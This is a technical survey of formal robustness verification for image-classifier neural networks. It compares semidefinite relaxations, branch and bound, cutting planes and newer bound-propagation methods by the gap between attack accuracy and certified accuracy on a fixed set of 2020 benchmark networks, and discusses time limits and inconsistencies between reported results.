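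With certified training, the verifier accounts for little of the gap. At radius 0.3, 2.88 points remained. Because R is known exactly, we can tell that 2.56 of those points are due to the attack and only 0.32 to the verifier. The barrier therefore depends on the network as well as on the method. Salman and colleagues point out that this success has limited value, because the network gets 39% of the digits wrong even without an attack.

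The same researchers measured accuracy only on small MNIST networks. For larger convolutional networks, they compared radii instead, using ten images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, PGD's radius was between 1.5 and 2 times the proved radius for every network, and the best relaxation again improved too little on the faster ones to matter. The theorem covers only methods that relax each unit on its own, so it does not limit methods that consider several units together or split them into cases.

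### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations constrain units jointly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use the fact that h = max(0, z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program cannot handle, so they introduce a new variable for every product of two quantities in the network and arrange these variables in a matrix. For values the network actually produces, this matrix is the product of a single vector with itself. Requiring this exactly would leave the problem as hard as before, so they require only that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), which makes the problem convex. The inputs are the weights, the ball and the bounds l and u, and the output is again a guaranteed margin.

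Their example has two inputs, each between −ε and ε, and two units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The largest possible value of h₁ + h₂ is 2ε, and each method computes an upper bound on it. Interval bounds give 4ε, because each unit alone can reach 2ε. The triangle relaxation gives 3ε. The semidefinite relaxation gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, because its matrix of products encodes the identity (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂². The right-hand side is at most 4ε², so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both equal 2ε.

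The advantage grows with size. For a random network with d inputs and m hidden units, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear-programming bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite one is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. (For a single unit in isolation, the order reverses and the triangle is tighter.)

They tested the method on 1,000 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1. For an adversarially trained network with four layers, PGD attacks caused errors on 9% of the digits. The semidefinite relaxation left 18% uncertified, and the linear program left all of them uncertified. But both programs took l and u from interval propagation, so this linear program was much looser than the one Salman and colleagues later solved. For a network trained to suit the linear relaxation, the results were almost the same, with 20% uncertified by the semidefinite relaxation and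 22% by the linear program. The number of unstable units probably explains much of this. For a typical digit, only 20% of that network's hidden units were unstable, compared with 75% in another network of the same size. On that other network, the linear program left 97% of the digits uncertified and the semidefinite relaxation left 20%.

On the adversarially trained network, PGD came closer on average to breaking the digits that the semidefinite method failed to certify. Their average margin after the attack was 1.2, against 4.5 for the certified digits. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack might break some of the uncertified digits, in which case part of the 9-point gap is due to PGD's weakness.

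Semidefinite verification is limited by its computing time. The matrix has an entry for every pair of units, and the solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per digit, five times as long as for the linear program. On a small MNIST network tested by Chiu and colleagues at a Euclidean radius of 1, a semidefinite verifier proved 53% of the images robust, while PGD's upper bound was 54% and the best triangle relaxation proved 9%. The semidefinite verifier took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow to run on the next larger network. The method also depends on good values of l and u, which it is too slow to compute. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the constraints that use these values inside the network, certification failed for more than 90% of the digits.

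### Branch and bound

Branch and bound tightens a relaxation by splitting unstable units, one at a time, into their on and off cases, so that those units no longer need to be relaxed. If the bound over the whole ball is negative, the program starts splitting, as BaB-Attack does, and drops every case with a positive bound. If no cases are left, the image is robust. If the program has split every unstable unit in a case and the bound is still negative, the network is linear in that case, so the bound is exact and an adversarial example exists.

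Each split adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0, and the program loses much of the benefit of splitting if it ignores that condition. Linear-programming solvers accept such conditions directly, but CROWN has no way to include them. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds them with a standard technique from optimisation. To bound a function f from below where z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz for some β ≥ 0 and bounds f − βz over the whole ball. Subtracting βz never raises the function where the condition holds, so the result is also a valid lower bound for f there. For example, suppose f = x, with x between −2 and 2, and z = x + 1. Ignoring the condition z ≥ 0 gives a lower bound of −2. With β = 1, f − βz = x − (x + 1) = −1, which is the true minimum of f under the condition.

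The same device detects impossible cases. In the toy network, unit a cannot be on while b is off, because that would require both x ≥ 0 and x < −1. In such a case, β-CROWN can raise the bound without limit by increasing its multipliers, so it discards the case. Plain CROWN does not detect impossible cases, which is why CROWN with branching alone is not a complete verifier.

Cheap bounds on many cases turned out to be better than careful bounds on a few. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an older program that chose which unit to split by the same rule but bounded each case with a linear-programming solver. On 100 CIFAR-10 problems, with a limit of an hour each, the older program examined about 1,000 cases on average and ran out of time on 36% of the problems. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 and ran out of time on 6%. (It ran on a graphics processor, so the hardware accounts for some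 of the difference.)

Branch and bound is limited by the number of cases, which can reach 2^N for N unstable units. An early split may also fail to tighten the bound. In the illustration with h₁ and h₂, the triangles give an upper bound of 3ε, and the bound stays at 3ε when h₁ is on. The program has to split h₂ as well to reach 2ε. In a real network, thousands of units may interact in this way.

### Cutting planes

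A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens the relaxation without removing any point that matters to the proof. In the toy network, b ≤ a + 1 holds for every x but does not follow from the two triangles. Adding it gives m = 1.2 + a − b ≥ 0.2 without splitting. Cuts get past the convex relaxation barrier because they can link several units, possibly in different layers.

The hard part is finding useful cuts. GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, takes cuts from a general mixed-integer solver and applies them through fast bound propagation. This works well on small networks. On large ones, the solver may not return a single cut before time runs out (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*). On image networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, GCP-CROWN with these cuts did no better than β-CROWN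 without them.

Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. Each unstable unit i has an indicator sᵢ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the search proves that the margin is positive whenever units 1 and 3 are both off, any adversarial example must have at least one of them on. The verifier can therefore add the constraint s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1 to the rest of the search. This cut may exclude outputs that the network can produce, but only ones already proved safe.

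Such a cut is useless without further work. If the search first split on unit 1, every open case on the other side of that split already has unit 1 on, so it already satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the proof and checking whether the proof still goes through. If unit 3 alone was enough, the cut becomes s₃ ≥ 1, which helps in every case where unit 3 is still undecided. The program also grows several shallow search trees before the main search, each with different splits, because a cut found in one tree is valid in all the others. When BICCOS finds no helpful cuts, it performs about as well as ordinary branch and bound.

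### Geometric loss, functional loss and the Euclidean norm

Most of these methods were developed for the largest-change norm, whose ball is a box. They did so much worse with Euclidean balls that researchers had to look more closely at where the looseness comes from. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, divide it into two losses. At each layer, the numbers entering the units can take only certain combinations of values. Geometric loss arises when the verifier replaces the set of possible combinations with a larger, simpler one. Functional loss arises when the linear function that the verifier then places below the ReLUs is not the best available for that larger set.

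By this accounting, all of α-CROWN's loss is geometric and none is functional. It encloses the combinations in a box by giving each unit its own l and u, and its linear bounds are tight for that box. The geometric loss can be large for a Euclidean ball, because enclosing an n-dimensional ball in a box multiplies its Euclidean radius by √n, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072).

The effect appears even in a single layer. Suppose the margin is −max(0, x₁) − … − max(0, xₙ), and the input lies in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 around zero. The true minimum is −√n, reached when all the inputs are equal and positive. Each input on its own can range from −1 to 1, so the top side of its triangle is (xᵢ + 1)/2. Replacing each max(0, xᵢ) with this line gives a linear lower bound on the margin, whose minimum over the ball is −(n + √n)/2. For n = 2 that is −1.71, against a true value of −1.41.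 For n = 3,072 it is about −1,564, against −55. Over the full box, where every input ranges from −1 to 1 independently, the true minimum is −n and the linear bound gives exactly that, so the looseness over the ball comes entirely from using the box to construct the bound.

Splitting units does not fix this quickly, because the initial box is too large and far too many units look unstable. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at a Euclidean radius of 0.25, Chiu and Zhang's group found that α-CROWN proved no images robust. BICCOS, with up to 150 seconds per image, proved 3.5%. PGD's upper bound was 98.5%. From these figures alone, a reader could not tell whether the 95-point gap came from a weak attack or weak proofs.

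SDP-CROWN, published in 2025, had already dealt with part of the problem. It borrows the semidefinite idea but adds only one parameter per layer, which ties the units together through the radius of the ball. In the one-layer example, it keeps the same slopes but changes the constant from −n/2 to −√n/2, which makes the bound exact. In deeper layers, the weights stretch and rotate the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. If the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin, the enclosing one has to be far wider, which brings back the geometric loss. There is also some functional loss when the ellipsoid is not centred at zero, because SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which optimises them for a box.

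The 2026 method addresses both losses. It keeps the tilted shape by describing it as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights, and it optimises the slopes for that shape. Doing this exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so the method instead checks a condition on the sizes of the matrix entries, which is stricter than necessary but takes much less computation. On the same MNIST network, SDP-CROWN proved 33% of the images robust, while the new method proved 90.5% in about four seconds per image, and adding branch and bound raised this to 96.5%. At least 93 of the 95 points that BICCOS had left undecided were therefore robust images, which means the attack's estimate was nearly exact.

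The benefit depends on the network. Chiu and colleagues also tested networks trained to limit how much small input changes can affect the output. On these networks, SDP-CROWN's simpler shapes were already close to the truth, and the new method added 2 to 11.5 points before branching.

### What more computing time removes

Extra time does not tighten the bounds from interval propagation or plain CROWN, which finish after a fixed amount of work. α-CROWN's bounds improve as it optimizes its slopes, until they reach the limit of its relaxation. A semidefinite solver that has not converged also gains from more time, up to the limit of its own relaxation. If an image's robustness is still unproved at that point, proving it requires a tighter relaxation or splitting the problem into subproblems.

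Branch and bound has no such limit and can prove more given more time, but the time needed depends on how loose the first bound was. If every split raises the bound by 0.1 in both cases it creates, an image whose first bound is −1 needs ten levels of splitting, or about a thousand cases. An image that starts at −2 needs twenty levels, or about a million cases. Doubling the time limit allows only one more level, whereas a tighter relaxation that starts the second image at −1 reduces its million cases to a thousand. Real searches are less regular, since some splits help far more than others and cuts can close many cases at once.

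With its better splitting rule, β-CROWN settled over 90% of the 100 CIFAR-10 problems within ten seconds, but 3% were still open after an hour. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the exact solver was still 18 points short of a full answer after an hour per problem, on an adversarially trained network with only 200 hidden units. More time mostly helps with robust images whose first bound is slightly negative. For those whose bound starts far below zero, such as nearly all the images in the Euclidean tests, no realistic time limit would have been enough, and proving robustness required a better relaxation.

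## The gap on the same networks from 2020 to 2026

The gap is easiest to interpret when the network, test images, radius and attack stay the same and only the verifier changes. A is then constant, so any narrowing of the gap comes from an equal rise in V, not from a stronger attack or a network that is easier to verify. One set of small image classifiers from 2020 comes close to meeting these conditions because researchers have kept testing new verifiers on it.

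### The seven networks

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) introduced the networks and a verifier called SDP-FO. "Verification-agnostic" means trained without verification in mind. SDP-FO solves the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues with memory that grows only in proportion to the number of units, whereas a standard solver would need about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 units.

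The seven networks come in two sizes. CNN-A has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and two fully connected layers. It has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 units. CNN-B has the same number of layers but more filters, with about 2 million parameters and 20,000 units. "Adv" in a network's name means it was trained adversarially. "Mix" means the training loss averaged the ordinary loss and the adversarial one, which raises ordinary accuracy but makes the network harder to verify. A final "4" means the training attack used a radius of 4.4/255 instead of 2.2/255, which makes proofs at 2/255 easier but lowers ordinary accuracy considerably.

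One network reads MNIST digits, and the test radius for it is 0.3. The other six classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with a test radius of 2/255. Both radii use the largest-change norm. Dathathri and colleagues reported these results:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Attack accuracy A | V, linear program | V, SDP-FO | Gap with SDP-FO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 98.6% | 80.0% | 0.2% | 43.4% | 36.6 points |
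| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 68.7% | 53.8% | 5.8% | 39.6% | 14.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 56.4% | 49.4% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 9.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% | 13.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 67.8% | 55.6% | 26.8% | 47.8% | 7.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% | 31.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 16.0 points |

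The last four rows use 500 test images. For the first three, Dathathri and colleagues report testing SDP-FO on 100 images and the linear program on 1,000. A sample of 100 cannot be right for all three rows, because no count out of 100 gives 43.4% or 39.6%. Both percentages would fit a sample of 500.

The network names can also be confusing. The best-known result of the 2020 work, a rise in certified accuracy on MNIST from about 1% to 88%, is for a different network, CNN-A-Adv, trained and tested at a radius of 0.1.

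The linear program was a weak baseline, so SDP-FO's large lead over it is less impressive than it looks. On CNN-B-Adv, even CROWN later proved 21.5% of a sample of 200 images robust, while the linear program had proved 2.2% of 500. SDP-FO was also very slow. Checking one wrong class for one image could take up to three hours on a graphics processor, and each image has nine wrong classes.

### Certified accuracy from PRIMA to BICCOS

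Later work on these networks used 200 test images. The table shows four of the verifiers for which Zhou and colleagues collected results when they introduced BICCOS, with the year each verifier appeared. PRIMA relaxes several units jointly.

| Network | PRIMA (2021) | β-CROWN (2021) | GCP-CROWN (2022) | BICCOS (2024) | Attack accuracy A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 44.5% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
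| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 41.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 37.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 38.0% | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

SDP-FO's results don't belong in this table because they come from a different sample. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, A was 53.8% in the 2020 test and 50.0% on the 200 images. Subtracting SDP-FO's 39.6% from 50.0% would give a gap of 10.4 points, but the gap on its own sample was 14.2 points.

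Averaged over the seven networks, the gap fell from 15.2 points with PRIMA to 7.9 with β-CROWN, 5.5 with GCP-CROWN and 3.0 with BICCOS. On CNN-B-Adv, 130 of the 200 images survived the attack. PRIMA proved 76 of them robust, β-CROWN 95, GCP-CROWN 98 and BICCOS 109, which left 21 unresolved.

Not every new verifier did better than the last. MN-BaB, a 2022 program that combines branch and bound with joint relaxations, proved fewer images robust than β-CROWN on all four networks with a reported MN-BaB result, even with a limit of 600 seconds per image instead of 200. Venus2, which relies on a mixed-integer solver, proved 47.5% of images robust on CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, more than β-CROWN, but only 35.5% on MNIST, about half of β-CROWN's figure. A chart of only the best result at each date omits these results and makes progress look smoother than it was.

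Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS on the same machine with the same time limit, so the comparison between these three is the fairest part of the table. They copied PRIMA's figures from earlier work, so better hardware may account for some of the improvement from PRIMA to β-CROWN.

The gap also doesn't reflect improvements in efficiency, because an image proved robust within the time limit counts the same however long the proof took. On CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS proved only seven more images robust than β-CROWN did. But for the images that needed branching and that each program settled, β-CROWN examined about 63,800 cases on average and BICCOS about 9,900.

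### The share of the gap that a new verifier closes

A gain of five points means little if the earlier gap was 60 points and a great deal if it was six. Dividing the gain by the earlier gap allows for this:

share closed = (V_new − V_old) / (A − V_old)

On CNN-B-Adv, GCP-CROWN left a gap of 65.0 − 49.0 = 16 points, and BICCOS gained 5.5, so it closed 34% of the gap. The same calculation for the other networks gives:

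| Network | PRIMA to β-CROWN | β-CROWN to GCP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN to BICCOS | PRIMA to BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 83% | −9% | 83% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 47% | 67% | 33% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 33% | 50% | 33% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 32% | 48% | 18% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 28% | 54% | 50% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 35% | 9% | 34% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 25% | 33% | 70% | 85% |
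| All six CIFAR-10 networks | 34% | 34% | 38% | 73% |

The shares of the gap closed by successive steps cannot be added, because each is measured against the smaller gap left by the step before. On CNN-B-Adv, the three steps left 65%, 91% and 66% of the gap that remained before each one, and multiplying these shares gives 39% of PRIMA's original gap.

The average gain on the six CIFAR-10 networks fell from 4.2 points to 2.8 and then 2.1, but each step closed a little over a third of the remaining gap. I would not make much of either pattern. The gains in points had to shrink as V approached A. The steady share is per method, not per year, and the methods came out at uneven intervals. PRIMA and β-CROWN both appeared in 2021, while GCP-CROWN and BICCOS were two years apart. Researchers also rarely publish a verifier that closes none of the gap, so published results will tend to show improvement.

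The share of the gap that a verifier closes is a very coarse measure when the gap is small. GCP-CROWN left three images unresolved on CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, so the 33% that BICCOS closed there is a single image.

The calculated share can also understate what a verifier achieved. A sound verifier can close only the verifier part of the earlier gap, R − V_old, so that part would be the fairest denominator. Since R is at most A, using it would give a share at least as large as the calculated one. For example, if 11 of the 21 unresolved images on CNN-B-Adv have adversarial examples that the attack missed, R would be 59.5%, and BICCOS would have closed 52% of the verifier part of the gap left by GCP-CROWN, instead of the calculated 34%.

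### What the earlier gaps consisted of

Later proofs also help explain earlier gaps. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS's certified accuracy was 16.5 points higher than PRIMA's, so at least 16.5 points of PRIMA's 27-point gap came from inputs that were robust but that PRIMA could not verify.

PRIMA left 213 cases unresolved over the seven networks, counting each image once per network, and BICCOS left 42. At least 171 of the 213 cases, or 80%, were therefore robust images that PRIMA had failed to prove robust. This is good evidence that weak proofs caused most of the gap on these networks. The remaining 42 cases, half of them on CNN-B-Adv, could be either robust images that BICCOS failed to prove robust or non-robust images that the attack missed.

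On the MNIST network, the question has a complete answer. BICCOS comes in several versions. The simplest uses only the cuts that it derives from its own search, and another adds the extra search trees described earlier. Both proved 76.5% of the digits robust, which equals A. (The default version, which can also add cuts from a general solver, reached 75.5%. GCP-CROWN, which relies on such cuts, also did slightly worse than plain β-CROWN on this network.)

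Since R lies between V and A, it must be 76.5% too. The network is proven robust on 153 of the 200 digits and misclassifies the other 47, with or without an attack. All of PRIMA's 32-point gap on this network was therefore the verifier part. PGD also did better here than on the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues tested at the same radius.

A gap of zero gives the exact value of R only for the 200 digits in the sample. Another 200 digits could easily give a figure several points higher or lower, and the attack figure on the 2020 sample was 80.0%. With a gap of zero, these 200 digits can also no longer be used to tell which of two verifiers proves more, since a better one can only reach the same result faster.

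### Sudden gains under the Euclidean norm

Progress was much less uniform when the perturbations were bounded by Euclidean balls. Chiu and colleagues ran several verifiers on five networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how much a network can amplify a change in its input. Two of them, CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv-4, come from the 2020 set. "Nor" means ordinary training. The branch-and-bound methods had 150 seconds per image, and the attack was PGD.

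| Network | Radius | β-CROWN (2021) | BICCOS (2024) | SDP-CROWN (2025) | 2026 method | 2026 method with branch and bound | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small Nor | 0.15 | 29.5% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small Adv | 0.25 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small Nor | 8/255 | 24% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
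| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 32/255 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

From β-CROWN to BICCOS, certified accuracy rose by exactly one point on every network, which closed between 1% and 2.5% of the gap. The 2026 method with branch and bound then closed 79% and 97% of the gap left by the best earlier verifier on the two MNIST networks, and 66%, 71% and 71% on the three CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST CNN-small Adv, the gap fell from 65.5 points to 2.

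The gains were sudden because most of the failures had the same cause. The older methods enclosed the ball in an oversized box, and a better shape made many proofs possible at once. In the largest-change series, by contrast, only a few difficult images were left by then, and each new method settled some of them.

Part of the jump was also catching up. β-CROWN and BICCOS were built mainly for the largest-change norm, so their Euclidean results do not reflect three years of work on the Euclidean problem. The table also leaves out the full semidefinite verifiers, which are tight but too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 units, so the jump is only in what fast verifiers can prove.

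On CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, which appears in both series, BICCOS left a gap of 1 point against largest-change perturbations of 2/255 and 50 points against Euclidean perturbations of 32/255. More images survived the attack in the Euclidean test (63.5% against 50.0%), so the larger gap does not come from a more damaging set of perturbations. Moving from β-CROWN to BICCOS closed 78% of the gap in the first case and 2% in the second. The share of the gap closed measures how well a verifier does on one combination of network, norm and radius, and it may be a poor guide to how well it does on another.

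### Small networks, old images and repeated tuning

Within these limits, the two series are strong evidence that verifiers have improved, because the networks did not change and a sound proof is valid regardless of the method used to find it. In 2020, proving 32.8% of the images robust on CNN-B-Adv took hours of computing per image. By 2024, BICCOS proved 54.5% of a different sample robust in an average of about 18 seconds per image, although on a much newer graphics processor.

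It is much less clear how far the improvement extends to other networks. The largest of the seven has four layers and about 2 million parameters, and in 2020 Dathathri and colleagues already described such networks as much smaller than modern ones. The most accurate of the seven misclassifies one photograph in five even without an attack. On a benchmark of larger CIFAR-100 networks, moving from β-CROWN to BICCOS closed only 12% of the gap, compared with 62% across the seven small networks.

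Tuning can also make a verifier look better than it would on networks its developers had never seen, though it cannot make a false proof valid. The developers of successive verifiers have worked with the same networks and the same 200 images since 2021, so they could see which changes raised the score. Zhou and colleagues also list settings specific to this benchmark, such as the number of optimisation steps and the learning rates. Reporting whichever version of BICCOS did best on each network would make it look better still, since the version that closed the MNIST gap is not the one that did best on the CIFAR-10 networks.

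One could measure how much tuning matters by training new networks with the 2020 recipe, choosing new test images and running the existing verifiers without changing their settings. The improvement would hold at least for networks of this kind if the gaps were about as small, but much larger gaps would mean that part of the apparent progress is specific to these seven networks and 200 images.

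## Time limits, small samples and unsound tools

On the seven networks from 2020, a new verifier often verifies only one or two more images out of 200 than the previous one. A difference that small can come from the time limit, the machine or the settings, and might not appear on another 200 images. A faulty verifier can also narrow the gap by counting images as verified when it hasn't proved them robust.

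### How a time limit changes certified accuracy

Because users stop a verifier after T seconds per image and count the unfinished images as unproved, certified accuracy depends on the limit:

V(T) = the share of test images that the verifier proves robust within T seconds

V(T) never falls as T grows. If a second machine does every step twice as fast, its result at a limit of T equals the first machine's result at 2T, so a time limit is hard to interpret unless the hardware is also reported. Memory also affects the result, because it limits how many cases a graphics processor can bound at once. Time limits can also apply to different units of work. SDP-FO had three hours for each wrong class, while the later verifiers mostly had 200 seconds per image.

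*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much depends on speed. Each split adds a condition that rules out some of the allowed inputs, so the verifier could compute tighter bounds for all the other hidden units. But this can take 10 seconds per case on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, so a program that handled cases one by one would finish only about 20 within a 200-second limit. Existing programs therefore compute these bounds once, at the start, and keep them. The simpler version of Clip-and-Verify uses the condition to shrink the box of inputs and then updates the bounds with formulas it already has, which takes about 0.3 seconds.

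A toy example has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The first unit receives x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and the second receives 5x₁ − x₂ − 7. Over the whole box, the second unit can receive as much as 5, so it is unstable. Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit. In the case where that unit is off, x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0, which requires x₂ to be at least 5/7 and x₁ to be at most 1. In this smaller box, the second unit receives at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.7, so it is also off and the verifier doesn't need to split it.

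Without clipping, the verifier did not finish checking a stability property of a quadrotor drone's neural network controller within three days. It took 58 hours with the simpler version of clipping and 22 hours with a more thorough version, which also optimises the bounds of individual units. Only the thorough version would have succeeded under a two-day limit, and none of the three would have under a 12-hour limit.

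More thorough bounding can also lower V, because it uses up time. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of units whose bounds Clip-and-Verify optimises on CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix:

| Units optimised | Images proved robust | Average number of cases | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s |

Optimising every unit reduced the number of cases by more than two thirds, but each case took so much longer that the program ran out of time on one image.

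### How many images a longer limit would add

Researchers often plot solving times the way VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, does in its reports. The horizontal axis counts the problems a verifier has solved, from easiest to hardest, and the vertical axis shows the time limit needed to solve that many. A long, flat start means the verifier solved many problems quickly. If the curve is steep where it meets the time limit, a slightly longer limit would probably add very few solved problems. The curves do not show which problems each verifier solved, so two verifiers with identical curves may have solved different ones.

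The average solving time puts an upper bound on how many images can have been slow. In the 2025 runs on CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN proved 94 images robust in an average of 8.25 seconds, or about 776 seconds in total. At most seven of them can have taken more than 100 seconds, so halving the 200-second limit would have lowered V by at most 3.5 points. On CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4, with 93 images and an average of 1.25 seconds, halving the limit would have lost at most one image. The limit could matter more for BICCOS, which averaged 17.76 seconds over 109 images on CNN-B-Adv in 2024, because up to 19 of those could have taken more than 100 seconds.

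β-CROWN's results give some idea of what a longer limit would add, which averages cannot show. It settled over 90 of 100 problems within ten seconds and 97 within an hour. An hour is about eight and a half doublings of ten seconds, so each doubling settled less than one more problem on average. If CNN-B-Adv behaves similarly, a limit of 400 seconds would hardly change the gap.

A few problems can be far harder than the rest. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the verifier without clipping needed about a second and 12,600 cases for a typical problem. One problem took 19 seconds and 5.5 million cases, and another was still unsolved at the 120-second limit. Zhou and colleagues solved that last problem in 7 to 9 seconds with clipping. A problem that one method leaves unsolved can therefore be easy for another, and the first method's plot doesn't show this.

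Each VNN-COMP benchmark has its own time limit. Clip-and-Verify used the competition's limits, which were 300 seconds for a set of CIFAR-10 networks and 100 seconds for larger networks trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The shorter limit therefore explains part of the gap on the larger networks, but the slow improvement in results with each doubling of the time limit suggests that this part is small.

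### The same test with two results

In 2024, BICCOS proved 54.5% of the images robust on CNN-B-Adv. When Zhou and colleagues reran it in 2025 as a baseline for Clip-and-Verify, it proved 51.0%. The gap on this network is therefore 10.5 points by the first result and 14 by the second. Duo Zhou is the first author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the program probably doesn't explain the difference.

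The attack accuracy is identical in both papers for all seven networks, which makes it very likely that the images and the attack results are the same. Both sets of runs had a limit of 200 seconds, and the optimiser took the same number of steps with the same learning rates. The hardware did change, from a data-centre graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory to a consumer one with 32. But the 2025 runs also repeated β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, and their results hardly moved. The table shows how many more or fewer of the 200 images each verifier proved robust in 2025:

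| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | −1 | +1 | −7 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | −2 | 0 | −5 |

A slower machine would probably have hurt all three verifiers. Only BICCOS lost more than two images, and only on the two larger networks.

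The cause is most likely a difference in settings. The 54.5% comes from an automatic mode that uses extra search trees and cuts from a general mixed-integer solver or leaves them out, depending partly on the size of the network. The simplest version of BICCOS proved 52.0% on CNN-B-Adv, and the version with extra trees proved 52.5%. The 2025 results are within one image of the automatic mode on the four smaller CIFAR-10 networks and within two images of the simplest version on the two larger ones. That pattern would be expected if the automatic mode no longer used the general solver's cuts on the larger networks.

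The solving times also fit this explanation. On CNN-B-Adv-4, the 2025 run averaged 4.7 seconds, close to the 4.4 seconds of the 2024 version with extra trees, while the automatic mode took 9.6 seconds. However, Zhou and colleagues do not state which version they ran, and the smaller memory may have affected BICCOS more than the others.

The discrepancy is large enough to reverse a trend. Averaged over the seven networks, the gap was 3.0 points with BICCOS in 2024 and 3.6 points in 2025 with a newer, stronger method, Clip-and-Verify combined with BICCOS. A chart that took each figure from the paper that introduced the method would show verification getting worse. When both methods were run on the same machine, the gap was 3.9 points with BICCOS and 3.6 with the new method.

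If the 2024 proofs are sound, at least 54.5% of these images are robust, even though a later program failed to prove some of them robust again. Someone who wants the best estimate of R could pool the proofs from all the runs. But pooling would be unfair when comparing two verifiers, since each should have the same hardware and time.

Smaller discrepancies are common. In 2024, β-CROWN proved one more MNIST digit than GCP-CROWN, and in 2025 it proved one fewer. Both papers cite the 2024 competition report for PyRAT, another verifier, but one gives 67 and 48 solved problems on the two large benchmarks and the other gives 68 and 49. In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues give two upper bounds for the same 30 problems: 29 in one table and 90%, or 27, in another. BICCOS solved 26 of them, so its gap to the upper bound is either 10 or 3.3 percentage points.

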